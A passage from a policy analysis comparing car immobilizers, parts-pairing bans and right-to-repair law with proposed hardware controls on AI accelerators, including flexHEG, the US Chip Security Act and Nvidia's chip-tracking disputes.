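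*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets a much stricter standard. It says it is essential that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, unless the attempt permanently disables the device. The memo argues that AI could cause a catastrophe so large that punishing the culprit afterwards would be pointless. Governments might also keep racing if they suspected that a rival could secretly break the rules.

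The disagreement is partly about time. If a forbidden training run takes months and inspectors visit every few weeks, tamper evidence gives other governments a chance to react before the model is finished. If the run takes days and ends before inspectors return, or the government doesn't care who finds out, only a lock that destroys the chip would help. Petrie and Aarne similarly consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking how an accelerator has been used, but want the case to disable the accelerator when the aim is to guarantee what its owner will do in future.

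Later work has moved towards Ansari's position. The memo predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 and said the technology could remove the need for chip registers and human inspections. The 2025 overview of the guarantee processor concluded that nobody could justify so much trust in an untested device, and that early versions would probably need occasional inspections and a record of where the chips were. Petrie and Aarne also believe that states can likely defeat the best cases now available, though they can't say what it would cost per chip.

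Tamper evidence is the more realistic goal for declared data centres, and it is cheaper. If a botched repair breaks a seal, the operator has to explain it to an inspector, but if the case is designed to destroy its contents, the same mistake destroys the accelerator. Tamper evidence is much less useful against smuggling, because no inspector will see the seal.

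## How law treated immobilizers and parts pairing

Governments have required carmakers to install immobilizers, but several have restricted parts pairing, a closely related technology that also binds one component to another. The European Union has required immobilizers in new cars since 1998, Australia since 2001 and Canada since 2007, and researchers credit them with a substantial fall in theft. Oregon, Washington and Colorado have banned most uses of parts pairing in consumer electronics.

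Repair laws are good evidence of which locks people will accept, because legislators had to specify which locks to exempt.

### Three bans on parts pairing

Oregon was the first state to ban some uses of parts pairing. Governor Tina Kotek signed the law in March 2024, according to *Oregon Passes Right to Repair Law*, a summary by the law firm Reinhart. The Oregon Legislature's *SB 1596* (2024) defines parts pairing as using software to identify component parts "through a unique identifier". Manufacturers may still pair parts, but in products first made and sold after 1 January 2025, they may not use pairing to stop an owner or independent shop from installing a working part, even one they haven't approved. They also may not use it to reduce the device's performance or to display misleading warnings that the owner can't immediately dismiss.

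The law also covers enrolment. Manufacturers must give owners and certified independent shops, free of charge, the tools they give their authorized shops. The definition of a tool includes software that "provisions, programs or pairs" a new part.

Two exceptions concern security and safety. Manufacturers need not supply anything that would override, without the owner's permission, "anti-theft or privacy security measures that the owner sets". They may also use pairing to limit a battery after a "thermal event", meaning overheating or fire. The original bill would have made manufacturers supply whatever a repairer needed to reset an electronic lock disabled during the repair. An amendment removed that duty, according to an Oregon Legislature summary.

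The anti-theft exception protects only locks that the owner sets. A passcode and Apple's Activation Lock qualify because the owner turns them on, but a lock that the manufacturer sets for its own purposes does not.

Washington's legislature passed its version in April 2025 by 94 votes to 1 in the House and 48 to 1 in the Senate. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1483* (2025) contains the same three prohibitions for products first made and sold after 1 January 2026. It adds an exception for "stand-alone biometric components for authentication purposes", such as a separate fingerprint sensor. The exception doesn't cover sensors built into commonly replaced parts such as the screen or battery, so a phone maker can't use it to lock every screen by putting a fingerprint sensor in it.

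Colorado's ban has the same starting date and biometric exception. Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1121* (2024) also lets manufacturers use pairing to record and display a device's repair history. Representative Brianna Titone, who sponsored it, said lawmakers delayed the law mainly because Apple needed time to change its phone design, according to Denver7's *Colorado right-to-repair law covering consumer electronics now in effect*.

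For farm equipment and powered wheelchairs, Colorado kept the duty that Oregon dropped. Manufacturers must supply what a repairer needs to reset a security lock disabled during a repair, and may do so through "appropriate secure release systems". The act exempts digital electronics, such as laptops, from this duty.

### From seven statutes to thirteen

The number of US states with repair laws rose from seven in September 2024 to 13 in July 2026, according to *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a guide for manufacturers by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Nine of the states cover consumer electronics, two cover cars, and four cover powered wheelchairs and similar devices. Only Colorado covers farm machinery. The guide lists bans on parts pairing in Oregon and Washington but not the one in Colorado's act.

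Some newer laws are weak. Kansas and Texas let a manufacturer refund or replace a product instead of supplying parts. The Texas law, which took effect in September 2026, also lets manufacturers require remote authorization or an internet connection before a part or tool works, according to *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026), a guide from the Tech Care Association, a trade group for repair shops. A Texas shop may therefore have a legal right to buy a screen but still need the manufacturer's server to enrol it.

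Legislators have also faced requests for more exceptions. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 959* (2025), as introduced, would have exempted alarm systems from the duty to supply parts and tools. It would also have criminalized possessing a signal jammer with intent to use it in a burglary.

Governments had hardly enforced any of these laws by 28 August 2026, when Techdirt published *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026). Earlier that month Acme Revival, a private company that connects customers with repair technicians, had sued three manufacturers in Colorado: Toast, which makes payment terminals for restaurants; Owl Labs, which makes meeting cameras; and Blackmagic Design, which makes film cameras. Techdirt's *Colorado Sees First Lawsuit Under ‘Right To Repair’ Law* (2026) quotes Acme as saying that it had received hundreds of requests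 to repair Toast devices and couldn't complete some because Toast failed or refused to supply what Acme needed.

In September a Denver repair shop sued the makers of Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses on similar grounds (Koo, 2026, *Makers Of Meta Glasses Won't Provide Repair Parts, Suit Says*). No court had ruled on the claims when these reports appeared. Colorado allows private suits, while most of the newer statutes leave enforcement to the state attorney general. Toast and Owl Labs sell mainly to businesses, so the cases may also test how far the law protects business owners.

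### The European rules on phones and repair

European law allows parts pairing but gives professional repairers a way to enrol new parts. Since June 2025, the EU's design rules for phones and tablets have required manufacturers to keep spare parts available for seven years after they stop selling a model. If a part is tied to the phone by serial number, the manufacturer must give professional repairers, without discrimination, the software they need to make the new part work fully. Owners who repair their own phones do not have the same right to the software.

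A broader directive on repair, adopted in 2024, applies from 31 July 2026. It requires manufacturers of listed products, including phones, washing machines and vacuum cleaners, to offer repairs at a reasonable price even after the legal guarantee has ended. They may not use contract terms, hardware or software to impede repair unless they have legitimate and objective reasons, such as protecting intellectual property. In particular, they may not obstruct independent repairers who use second-hand, compatible or 3D-printed parts that comply with the law.

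The European exception is much vaguer than Oregon's. A phone maker could probably defend a locked fingerprint sensor as a legitimate privacy measure, and might try the same argument for a screen. The European approach is easier to adapt to new kinds of parts, but repairers will have to wait for courts or regulators to decide what counts as a good reason for locking a part.

### Servers and data centres

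Most repair laws do not cover data centre equipment. Oregon's and Washington's laws cover only products generally used for personal, family or household purposes, and exempt any product that has never been on retail sale. Either condition excludes an AI accelerator sold only to server makers. New York's law excludes equipment that manufacturers sell only under contracts with businesses or governments.

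The EU directive covers servers and data storage equipment, but only those that consumers bought. The EU's separate design rules for servers are more relevant. Since March 2020 they have barred manufacturers from fastening or sealing servers in ways that prevent repairers from removing processors, memory, motherboards and expansion cards. A tamper-proof case around a whole server would seem to conflict with this, though a sealed module that technicians could remove in one piece might not.

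Right-to-repair laws in Colorado and Minnesota cover business equipment, including machines in data centres, according to *Colorado Adds Electronics to Right to Repair Protections* by iFixit, a company that sells repair tools and campaigns for repair laws. Minnesota's law exempts "critical infrastructure" without defining it, and iFixit feared the exemption might extend to any device connected to the internet.

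| | Ban on parts pairing | Security exceptions | Data-centre equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Yes, for new products from 2025 | Owner-set locks; overheated batteries | Not covered |
| Washington | Yes, for new products from 2026 | Owner-set locks; separate biometric sensors | Not covered |
| Colorado | Yes, for new products from 2026 | Owner-set locks; separate biometric sensors; repair records | Covered |
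| Minnesota | No specific ban | Disclosures that would compromise cybersecurity | Covered, except undefined "critical infrastructure" |
| EU directive | Ban on techniques that impede repair | Legitimate and objective reasons | Servers listed, but only if a consumer bought them |

Computer companies tried to narrow Colorado's right-to-repair law in 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Exempt Critical Infrastructure from Right to Repair* (2026) describes a bill to exempt information technology equipment intended for systems so vital that their failure would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The Senate passed the bill 22–13 on 16 April, but a House committee rejected it 7–4 on 27 April.

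IBM and Cisco, which makes network equipment, supported the bill. One sponsor, Representative Anthony Hartsook, said adversaries could use repair information to learn how to break into a system, according to KUNC's *State lawmakers stand up for Colorado’s landmark Right to Repair consumer protections* (2026). Chris Bresee, a lobbyist for American electrical manufacturers, told lawmakers that fixing a smartphone was different from modifying the systems that "keep our lights on".

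Billy Rios, who runs a company that defends infrastructure against hackers, replied that operators themselves have to respond to an attack and would be slower without repair tools and information. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer group, objected that the definition could exempt any product used somewhere in critical infrastructure. Titone said the companies wanted to protect profitable repair contracts, and iFixit's *A New Colorado Bill Could Blow a Hole* accused Cisco of the same motive.

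Both sides had a financial interest, but Rios's argument is the harder one for the manufacturers to answer. Documentation that helps an attacker may also help the operator, who has to act quickly. The issue will probably return, since Governor Jared Polis has acknowledged that the laws may need more exclusions and that discussion should continue, including about critical infrastructure.

Colorado's current ban would seem to apply to an accelerator that refuses to run with an unapproved replacement controller. The exception for locks set by the owner would not help, because this lock restrains the owner. But the act does not require manufacturers to supply tools or parts in violation of federal law, and it does not authorize anyone to alter equipment so that it breaks federal rules. A lock that Congress required would therefore probably survive, while one that a chipmaker chose to add would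 be at more risk. A lock that accepts any part signed by the right company might escape the ban because it identifies a brand rather than an individual part. AMD's processor lock works similarly, accepting any firmware signed by the right server maker.

### The Deere cases

Repair statutes did little for tractor owners because Oregon and Washington exempt farm machinery. Farmers used antitrust law instead, arguing that Deere had a monopoly on repairs that only its full software could complete and that it used that monopoly to overcharge them.

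Several farmers sued in 2022, and their cases were later combined in a federal court in Illinois. In 2023 four of the largest equipment makers tried to settle the dispute by promising farm groups access to diagnostic tools, and in return the groups agreed not to support laws that demanded more. The promised tools were often unavailable, too expensive or worse than the dealers' versions, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*, and the agreements could hardly be enforced.

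The FTC sued Deere in January 2025, first with two states and later with five. According to a summary by Paul, Weiss, the FTC cited internal documents as evidence that Deere saw the restrictions as a way to sell more parts. Deere argued that it couldn't monopolize repairs because its dealers, not Deere itself, performed them. In June 2025 Judge Iain Johnston rejected that argument, at least at that stage, and let the case continue. He reasoned that Deere decided who could have the tool and so controlled who could compete.

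His ruling also considered what farmers knew about costs when they bought their tractors. Under a 1992 Supreme Court decision about Kodak copiers, a court can find that a company has a monopoly over repairs to its own products if buyers can't work out the lifetime cost when they choose a brand. Johnston thought that farmers who knew about the software restrictions might still not realize how much those restrictions would cost them over a tractor's life.

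In April 2026 Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle the farmers' case. The money would go to farmers who had paid its dealers for repairs to large equipment since January 2018. Deere would also make the digital tools for maintenance, diagnosis and repair available for 10 years. Deere said the settlement ended the case "with no finding of wrongdoing", according to Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit*.

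Many repair advocates thought the terms were poor. Willie Cade, a longtime campaigner, calculated that about $79 million would remain after legal fees. That is about $395 for each of more than 200,000 farmers, which he said was less than one dealer service call cost. He also objected that farmers would have to base their claims on records of labour hours that only Deere held, and that "fair and reasonable" prices did not mean the prices dealers paid.

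Wilson Farms, one of the plaintiffs, filed a 53-page objection arguing that farmers would lose more by giving up the right to sue together over repairs than they would gain from the settlement. The farm's owner, Jared Wilson, had said that in 2019 a dealer kept his fertilizer spreader for 28 days before fixing it. The judge preliminarily approved the settlement in May 2026, and the objection was still pending in July. Without the settlement, the farmers might have lost at trial or won only after years of appeals, though 404 Media thought Deere was losing badly.

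Farmers get no money from the FTC settlement of 8 July 2026, but they gain much firmer repair rights. For 10 years, Deere must offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair resources as its dealers. It must also offer them new tools once more than half of its American dealer locations have them. Prices depend partly on what dealers pay and on what farmers can afford. Dealers may not retaliate against owners who do their own repairs, and Deere must send the FTC compliance reports. Farmers keep their right to sue. Nathan Proctor of the consumer group US PIRG, who had criticized the April terms, called these terms much better.

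A tractor can work for 30 years or more, so the duty will end while most of the machines it covers are still in use. But the settlement has support from both parties. Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chairman of the FTC, praised the settlement for its "real, tangible benefits", though he had voted against filing the case.

One term requires Deere to let owners restart a machine after an emissions-related shutdown, a lock that protects people other than the owner. A week earlier, the EPA had issued guidance on emissions repairs, following a presidential memorandum on the "freedom to fix". Lawmakers had required emissions controls for the public's benefit, but officials relented when the shutdowns left farmers unable to finish their work.

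### What manufacturers argued, and what the public wanted

Apple has defended parts pairing with arguments about privacy, quality and theft. Manufacturers have also defended it on safety grounds, because a badly made battery can catch fire.

In February 2024 an Apple engineer told Oregon legislators that the company agreed with most of their repair bill, but that the ban on parts pairing would weaken security by forcing phones to accept parts of unknown origin. Google supported the bill. Microsoft, which had once opposed repair laws, supported Washington's, according to GeekWire. Large manufacturers therefore disagreed about how much pairing their products needed.

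In a 2021 report to Congress on repair restrictions, the FTC had already accepted that intellectual property rights mattered but found many of the other justifications less persuasive, according to Faegre Drinker. A restriction can be useful and still be broader than its purpose requires. For example, a manufacturer has to authenticate a phone's fingerprint sensor to keep strangers out, but it doesn't have to authenticate the display.

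Legislators seem to have accepted this reasoning. They answered the fire argument with Oregon's battery exception, the privacy argument with the biometric exception, and the quality argument by requiring repairers to tell customers when they use parts from other suppliers. To address theft, they exempted locks set by the owner but not locks on ordinary parts. Apple's 2024 decision to accept used parts unless the donor phone was locked showed that a phone could block stolen parts without blocking all other parts.

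Carmakers made a different security argument in Massachusetts, where a 2020 ballot measure required them to open the data that cars send by radio. Their campaign warned that stalkers could use the data to find drivers. In 2023 the federal car-safety regulator told carmakers that open remote access could let attackers control steering or brakes. Two months later it accepted short-range access as a safer way to comply. A federal judge dismissed the carmakers' challenge in February 2025, and their appeal was still pending in July 2026.

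Polls and votes show strong support for repair access. In a 2022 Consumer Reports survey, 84 per cent of Americans supported requiring manufacturers to make parts and information available to owners and independent shops. In a 2020 Eurobarometer survey, 79 per cent of EU citizens thought manufacturers should have to make digital devices easier to repair. In Massachusetts, 75 per cent of voters approved the 2020 measure, and in Maine, 84 per cent approved a similar one in 2023.

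It is easy to support repair in a survey because the questions usually don't mention a cost. The Massachusetts vote is better evidence of public support, because voters had heard months of expensive advertising about the risks. People can want both a car that thieves can't start and a garage that can replace its key. Most people in the 1999 Australian survey wanted compulsory immobilizers, so support for repair doesn't mean that the public dislikes locks in general.

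### Registries for car security codes

Immobilizers could have caused the same conflict as tractors. If only dealers could enrol keys, every lost key would mean a trip to a dealer, and a locksmith or independent garage couldn't replace an engine computer. But publishing the security codes would help thieves, so regulators and carmakers chose to have carmakers release the codes to people outside their networks only after those people have been vetted.

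In the United States, the National Automotive Service Task Force runs the registry. To join, a locksmith must have a business licence and insurance and pass a criminal background check. For each job, the locksmith must check the customer's identity and right to the car, keep a signed record and then use a personal login to get the code from the carmaker. If the police later find that a thief used an enrolled key to steal a car, they can trace who requested the code.

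Massachusetts wrote this system into its repair law. Carmakers may leave immobilizer reset information out of the general package they give garages, but owners and garages must be able to get it through the task force's secure release system or a similar one. Carmakers and repair groups adopted much of the Massachusetts law in a national agreement in 2014. Maine's repair law exempts immobilizers and other security features. In May 2026 a US House committee approved a bill that would turn the industry agreements into federal law and let the FTC enforce them.

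The European scheme is called SERMI, short for security-related repair and maintenance information. Accredited inspection bodies check a garage and each employee who will handle security work, including their criminal records. Each approved employee gets a digital certificate for logging in to the carmakers' websites. Countries have introduced the scheme one by one since 2023. Before SERMI, each carmaker could set its own conditions.

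Small firms have to spend money and time on registries. Registries also can't stop tools that bypass the code, or a trusted person who misuses a login, as the theft of about 150 Jeeps with codes from a manufacturer's database showed. But they separate the decision to require authorization for a part from the decision to let only the manufacturer's own network give it, while Deere and Apple kept the two together. With a registry, a locksmith who competes with the dealer can enrol a key without making the lock weaker for everybody else.

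Colorado's tractor law uses similar language, "secure release systems," and its lawmakers may have had the car registry in mind. The Deere settlement uses a simpler method, letting any owner buy or license the resources. This makes sense because the software lock is not mainly meant to stop tractor theft. Codes that would help thieves need more careful handling than codes that only help owners make repairs.

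### Copyright law and the tools

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act, added in 1998, prohibits breaking digital locks that control access to copyrighted work. Congress had films and music in mind, but the software in a tractor is also copyrighted. An owner who has a right to bypass a lock may still have no lawful way to buy the tool for doing so.

The section separately prohibits breaking a lock and making or selling tools designed mainly for that purpose. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, may grant exemptions from the first prohibition, but the statute gives no power to grant exemptions from the second. A farmer may therefore be allowed to break the lock on a tractor even though it is illegal for a company to sell the farmer a program for doing so. Someone who deliberately sells such tools for profit faces up to five years in prison for a first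 offence.

The exemptions have grown gradually:

- In 2015 the Librarian allowed owners to bypass locks on cars and tractors for repair, after a year's delay. Deere had opposed this and told the Copyright Office that buyers got an implied licence to operate the software. Owners had to do the work themselves.
- In 2018 the exemption was extended to let owners hire someone else, and to cover phones and home appliances.
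- In 2021 it was widened to almost all software-controlled devices designed mainly for consumers.
- In 2024 it was extended to food equipment in shops and restaurants, including soft-serve machines like those at McDonald's.

In 2024, campaigners asked for an exemption covering all commercial and industrial equipment, and offered evidence about business computer systems and soft-serve machines. The Copyright Office found the evidence sufficient only for the food equipment. Repairers of servers therefore have weaker protection under federal copyright law than repairers of laptops, even in Colorado. The office plans to recommend renewing the exemption for consumer devices, according to the Tech Care Association. Comments on new proposals were due by 7 December 2026.

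Courts have sometimes protected toolmakers anyway. In 2004 a federal appeals court lifted an order against a company that sold chips for refilled Lexmark toner cartridges, which the printers would otherwise have rejected. The same year another court allowed the sale of a universal remote control for garage doors because opening one's own garage door did not infringe copyright. A third court later took a stricter view, so a toolmaker can't be sure of winning. Small companies may give up because they can't afford a trial.

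The ban on tools probably did more to change how they were traded than to stop the trade. Farmers got their programs from foreign forums, where American law was hard to enforce, without the warranty or reliable updates that a lawful supplier could have offered. State repair laws partly avoid this problem by requiring the manufacturer to supply the tool.

### Why the locks fared differently

There are four possible reasons why governments required immobilizers but restricted parts pairing. Immobilizers benefit the owner, while pairing often doesn't. More people can enrol a replacement key than could enrol a screen or tractor controller. Manufacturers earned more from restricted repairs than from keys. Buyers may also have understood one lock better than the other.

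| Lock | Who mainly benefits | Who can enrol a replacement | Manufacturer profits from the restriction | What buyers knew | Legal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car immobilizer | The owner | Dealers and vetted outsiders | Somewhat, through keys | Little | Compulsory in many countries |
| Separate fingerprint sensor | The owner | Mostly the manufacturer | Probably | Little | Washington and Colorado allow the lock |
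| Phone screen | Mostly the manufacturer | Only the manufacturer's network at first | Probably | Little | Three states ban the lock |
| Tractor control unit | The manufacturer, and partly the public | Only dealers at first | Yes, according to the FTC | Something, but not the lifetime cost | Deere must share the tools |
| Game console | The manufacturer and games publishers | The manufacturer | Yes | Most expect the lock | Many repair laws exempt consoles |

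Washington and Colorado allow a phone manufacturer to lock a separate fingerprint sensor but not the screen. Profit and disclosure can't explain the difference, because both parts can come from the same manufacturer, in the same device, with the same repair shops and about the same amount of disclosure. The likely reason is that the owner's privacy depends on the sensor.

Disclosure is the weakest explanation. Most drivers accept immobilizers without knowing their car has one. Disclosure mattered more in the Deere case because courts in antitrust cases consider whether buyers could foresee repair costs. Clear labelling might have weakened the FTC's case, but it would not have helped a farmer whose tractor stopped working during harvest.

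Profit explains some of the anger and gave the FTC evidence of a motive. But carmakers also profit from keys and repairs, and the law lets them keep the immobilizer while requiring some of them to share the codes. A manufacturer's profit seems to matter most when nobody else can do the repair, so it is hard to separate profit from the question of who can enrol a part.

Oregon, Washington and Colorado all exempt game consoles from their repair laws, even though a console's lock mainly protects publishers from piracy. Legislators can evidently accept a lock that serves someone other than the owner if they consider that party's interest legitimate. The console industry also lobbied for the exemption, and a broken console costs its owner much less than a broken tractor.

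The cases suggest that lawmakers tolerate a lock or reject it based on its purpose, and that whether a tolerated lock then causes trouble depends on who has access to enrolment. Congress had endorsed the public purpose of the emissions shutdowns on tractors, but the shutdowns became a political problem because farmers needed a dealer to restart their machines.

There are only a few cases to compare. Manufacturers tend to keep enrolment to themselves when it is profitable, so no country offers a clean test of exclusive enrolment apart from profit. The best available evidence is how the car industry changed over time. When registries opened, immobilizers became no less strict, and the dispute over who could replace a car key largely faded.

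## The political response to controls on AI chips

American politicians have so far focused on tracking AI chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters to show that advanced AI chips have not reached China or another country under an American arms embargo. In early December 2026 it was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill. No bill to bind chips to a controller seems to have come to a vote, so reactions to the Chip Security Act are the closest evidence of how people might respond to such a requirement.

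### From location checks to a choice of methods

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the bill in the House of Representatives from May 2025. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

The first draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Within a year, the department would also have had to study stronger measures, including checks on what work a chip was doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Those methods could have included a remote off-switch. If Commerce judged any of the measures appropriate, it would have had to require them within two more years.

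Later drafts gave Commerce more choice. A July 2025 draft on the House website counted on-site audits as a security mechanism. Huizenga prepared a version for that year's defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), but it did not become law. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga said the bill had benefited from the Trump administration's technical help and industry feedback, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

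In June 2026 Huizenga offered new text for the next defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic attestations, in which an American company or another that Commerce trusts confirms that it can account for all the chips
- location checks in which a chip answers a signal from a trusted server
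- any other method that Commerce thinks can show that nobody has diverted the chip

Commerce would choose among them and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The table shows how the bill changed. Its March column relies on passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026).

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a chip needs before export | Location verification | A mechanism from the list, as far as practicable | A mechanism from the list, as far as Commerce's own study recommends |
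| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds a stronger mechanism appropriate | It must require it | It may require it | It may require it |
| Reports of possible diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory under the final rule | Commerce may make them compulsory |

Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, thinks the bill has become too weak and too slow. The Commerce Department could take two years to finish its study and another two to act on it, so stronger mechanisms might not arrive until four years after the bill passes. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an operator who knows the date could move chips in or out before the inspectors arrive.

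Inspectors also need the owner's cooperation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, after Nvidia could not inspect some shipments, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government only $12 million up to 2031, mostly for ten extra staff. The estimate is a poor guide to chipmakers' costs, because the office doesn't count conditions on an export licence as a new burden on business.

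### Into the defence bill

The defence bill that the House passed contained no comparable chip provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Supporters therefore needed the negotiators who reconcile the House and Senate versions to add them.

A scandal at Nvidia helped supporters of the controls. In late October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had close ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned, but the board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump had lobbied its members. Beijing rejected the espionage claim, and Huang told senators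 he did not believe it. Megaspeed also faced allegations that it had helped to supply restricted chips to China. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof but was still investigating.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chip exports in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. According to Eastland, his was the last approval the negotiators needed, and sources said the three bills had changed very little. When Eastland reported the agreement, the negotiators had not released their text and both chambers still had to vote, so the final wording may differ from Huizenga's June amendment.

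### What a location signal can prove

The location check is the most technical option in the bill. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 5 milliseconds of sending the number, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. That rules out Hainan, China's southernmost province, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

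A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, since network congestion can also cause delays. The check also depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. A smuggler who extracted the key could use a cheap computer in Singapore to reply in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

The check uses the same kind of challenge and response as an immobilizer, but the chip keeps working if the answer is late or missing. If a check fails, the June amendment would let Commerce require a report after allowing reasonable time to repair the mechanism.

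Huizenga's amendment also states that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function. Its examples are a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. A design that stops an accelerator from running without its governing controller would clearly be another such mechanism. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware.

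These clauses limit what the act directs Commerce to do, but they do not ban kill switches. The amendment leaves Commerce's other export powers intact and still directs it to study any appropriate method of preventing unauthorized use. A future Commerce secretary might try to use those provisions to require kill switches, though chipmakers would have a strong argument that Congress had considered compulsory shutdowns and declined to order them.

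Tracking also can't detect when someone in China rents a chip over the internet, because the chip stays where it should be. In his opening statement, Scott complained that Chinese developers use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand this way (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A separate Commerce rule has required licences for some of these rentals since 19 November.

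### Can chipmakers track their chips?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives responding in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." He made the remark to MIT Technology Review, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

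Foster, who sponsors the bill, said that the representatives never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, but the company's own product lends his account some support. In December 2025, three months before the association called tracking untested, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, which can show which country a customer's chips are in.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would make the Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Huang and Nvidia's general counsel were due to face Congress that week.

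Nvidia Fleet Intelligence sends readings from the customer's servers to a cloud service that Nvidia operates, according to TecnoAndroid's Italian report *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On the two newest generations of chip, it can also verify cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but the company gave no starting date for the requirement that foreign neoclouds use it and did not explain how auditors would check locations.

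The association may have had a harder kind of tracking in mind than Foster did. Software can report where an honest customer's chips are, and Nvidia evidently has such software. Tracking a smuggler's chips is much harder, because the smuggler can leave the software off. To be useful, the bill needs a way to track smugglers' chips, though a chip that stops reporting would at least give investigators a reason to visit.

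Huang told the senators that smuggling happened too far down the supply chain for Nvidia to follow, among "our customers' customers' customer". This is probably true of much of the trade, and it helps explain why sponsors want the chip itself, or somebody responsible for it, to report after the sale.

### Beijing's questions about the H20

China gave Nvidia a reason to oppose even the suggestion of a hidden control in its chips. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful accelerator, to comply with American export limits so it could keep selling in China. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain whether the H20 had a back door, a hidden means of outside access. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking and American experts' claims that the technology for locating chips and shutting them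 down remotely was already mature.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any back door, and the regulator published no evidence of one. A few days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement against back doors and kill switches. He argued that a secret or compulsory way to disable a chip would give hackers a single point to attack and damage trust in American technology.

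Nvidia accepts some tracking. It offers Fleet Intelligence because the customer installs the software and can see what it does, but it objects to hardware controls that the customer can't turn off. A binding enforced by the accelerator would be such a control, even if the manufacturer fully disclosed it.

Chinese officials afterwards discouraged companies from buying the H20. Parameter, a financial news site, later reported that they had blocked domestic technology companies from buying Nvidia hardware after national security reviews. Beijing has also repeatedly accused the American bills' sponsors of weaponizing trade and technology, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

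China questioned Nvidia about the H20 when the Chip Security Act was only a proposal and no rule required the chip to include tracking. Foreign governments may therefore react to what they think a chip could do, and it is very hard for a manufacturer to prove that a chip with billions of transistors contains nothing hidden. Published designs and outside testing would help, but a government that already wanted to favour its own chipmakers would have little reason to accept the results.

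### Do controls drive buyers away?

Huang has long argued that American companies need to compete in China. The argument is that if the United States makes its chips harder to buy or to trust, customers will turn to other suppliers, who will earn more and improve faster. The same argument applies to mandatory hardware controls, since a buyer may prefer a slower chip that no foreign government can monitor or disable.

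In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent since the start of the Biden administration. Eastland reports that Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026.

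But Nvidia lost those sales while the United States was banning exports of its best chips, so the fall in its share doesn't show how buyers respond to tracking. The H20 dispute is more relevant, because Chinese officials gave security as their reason. But they also had a commercial motive, since Chinese companies such as Huawei make competing accelerators.

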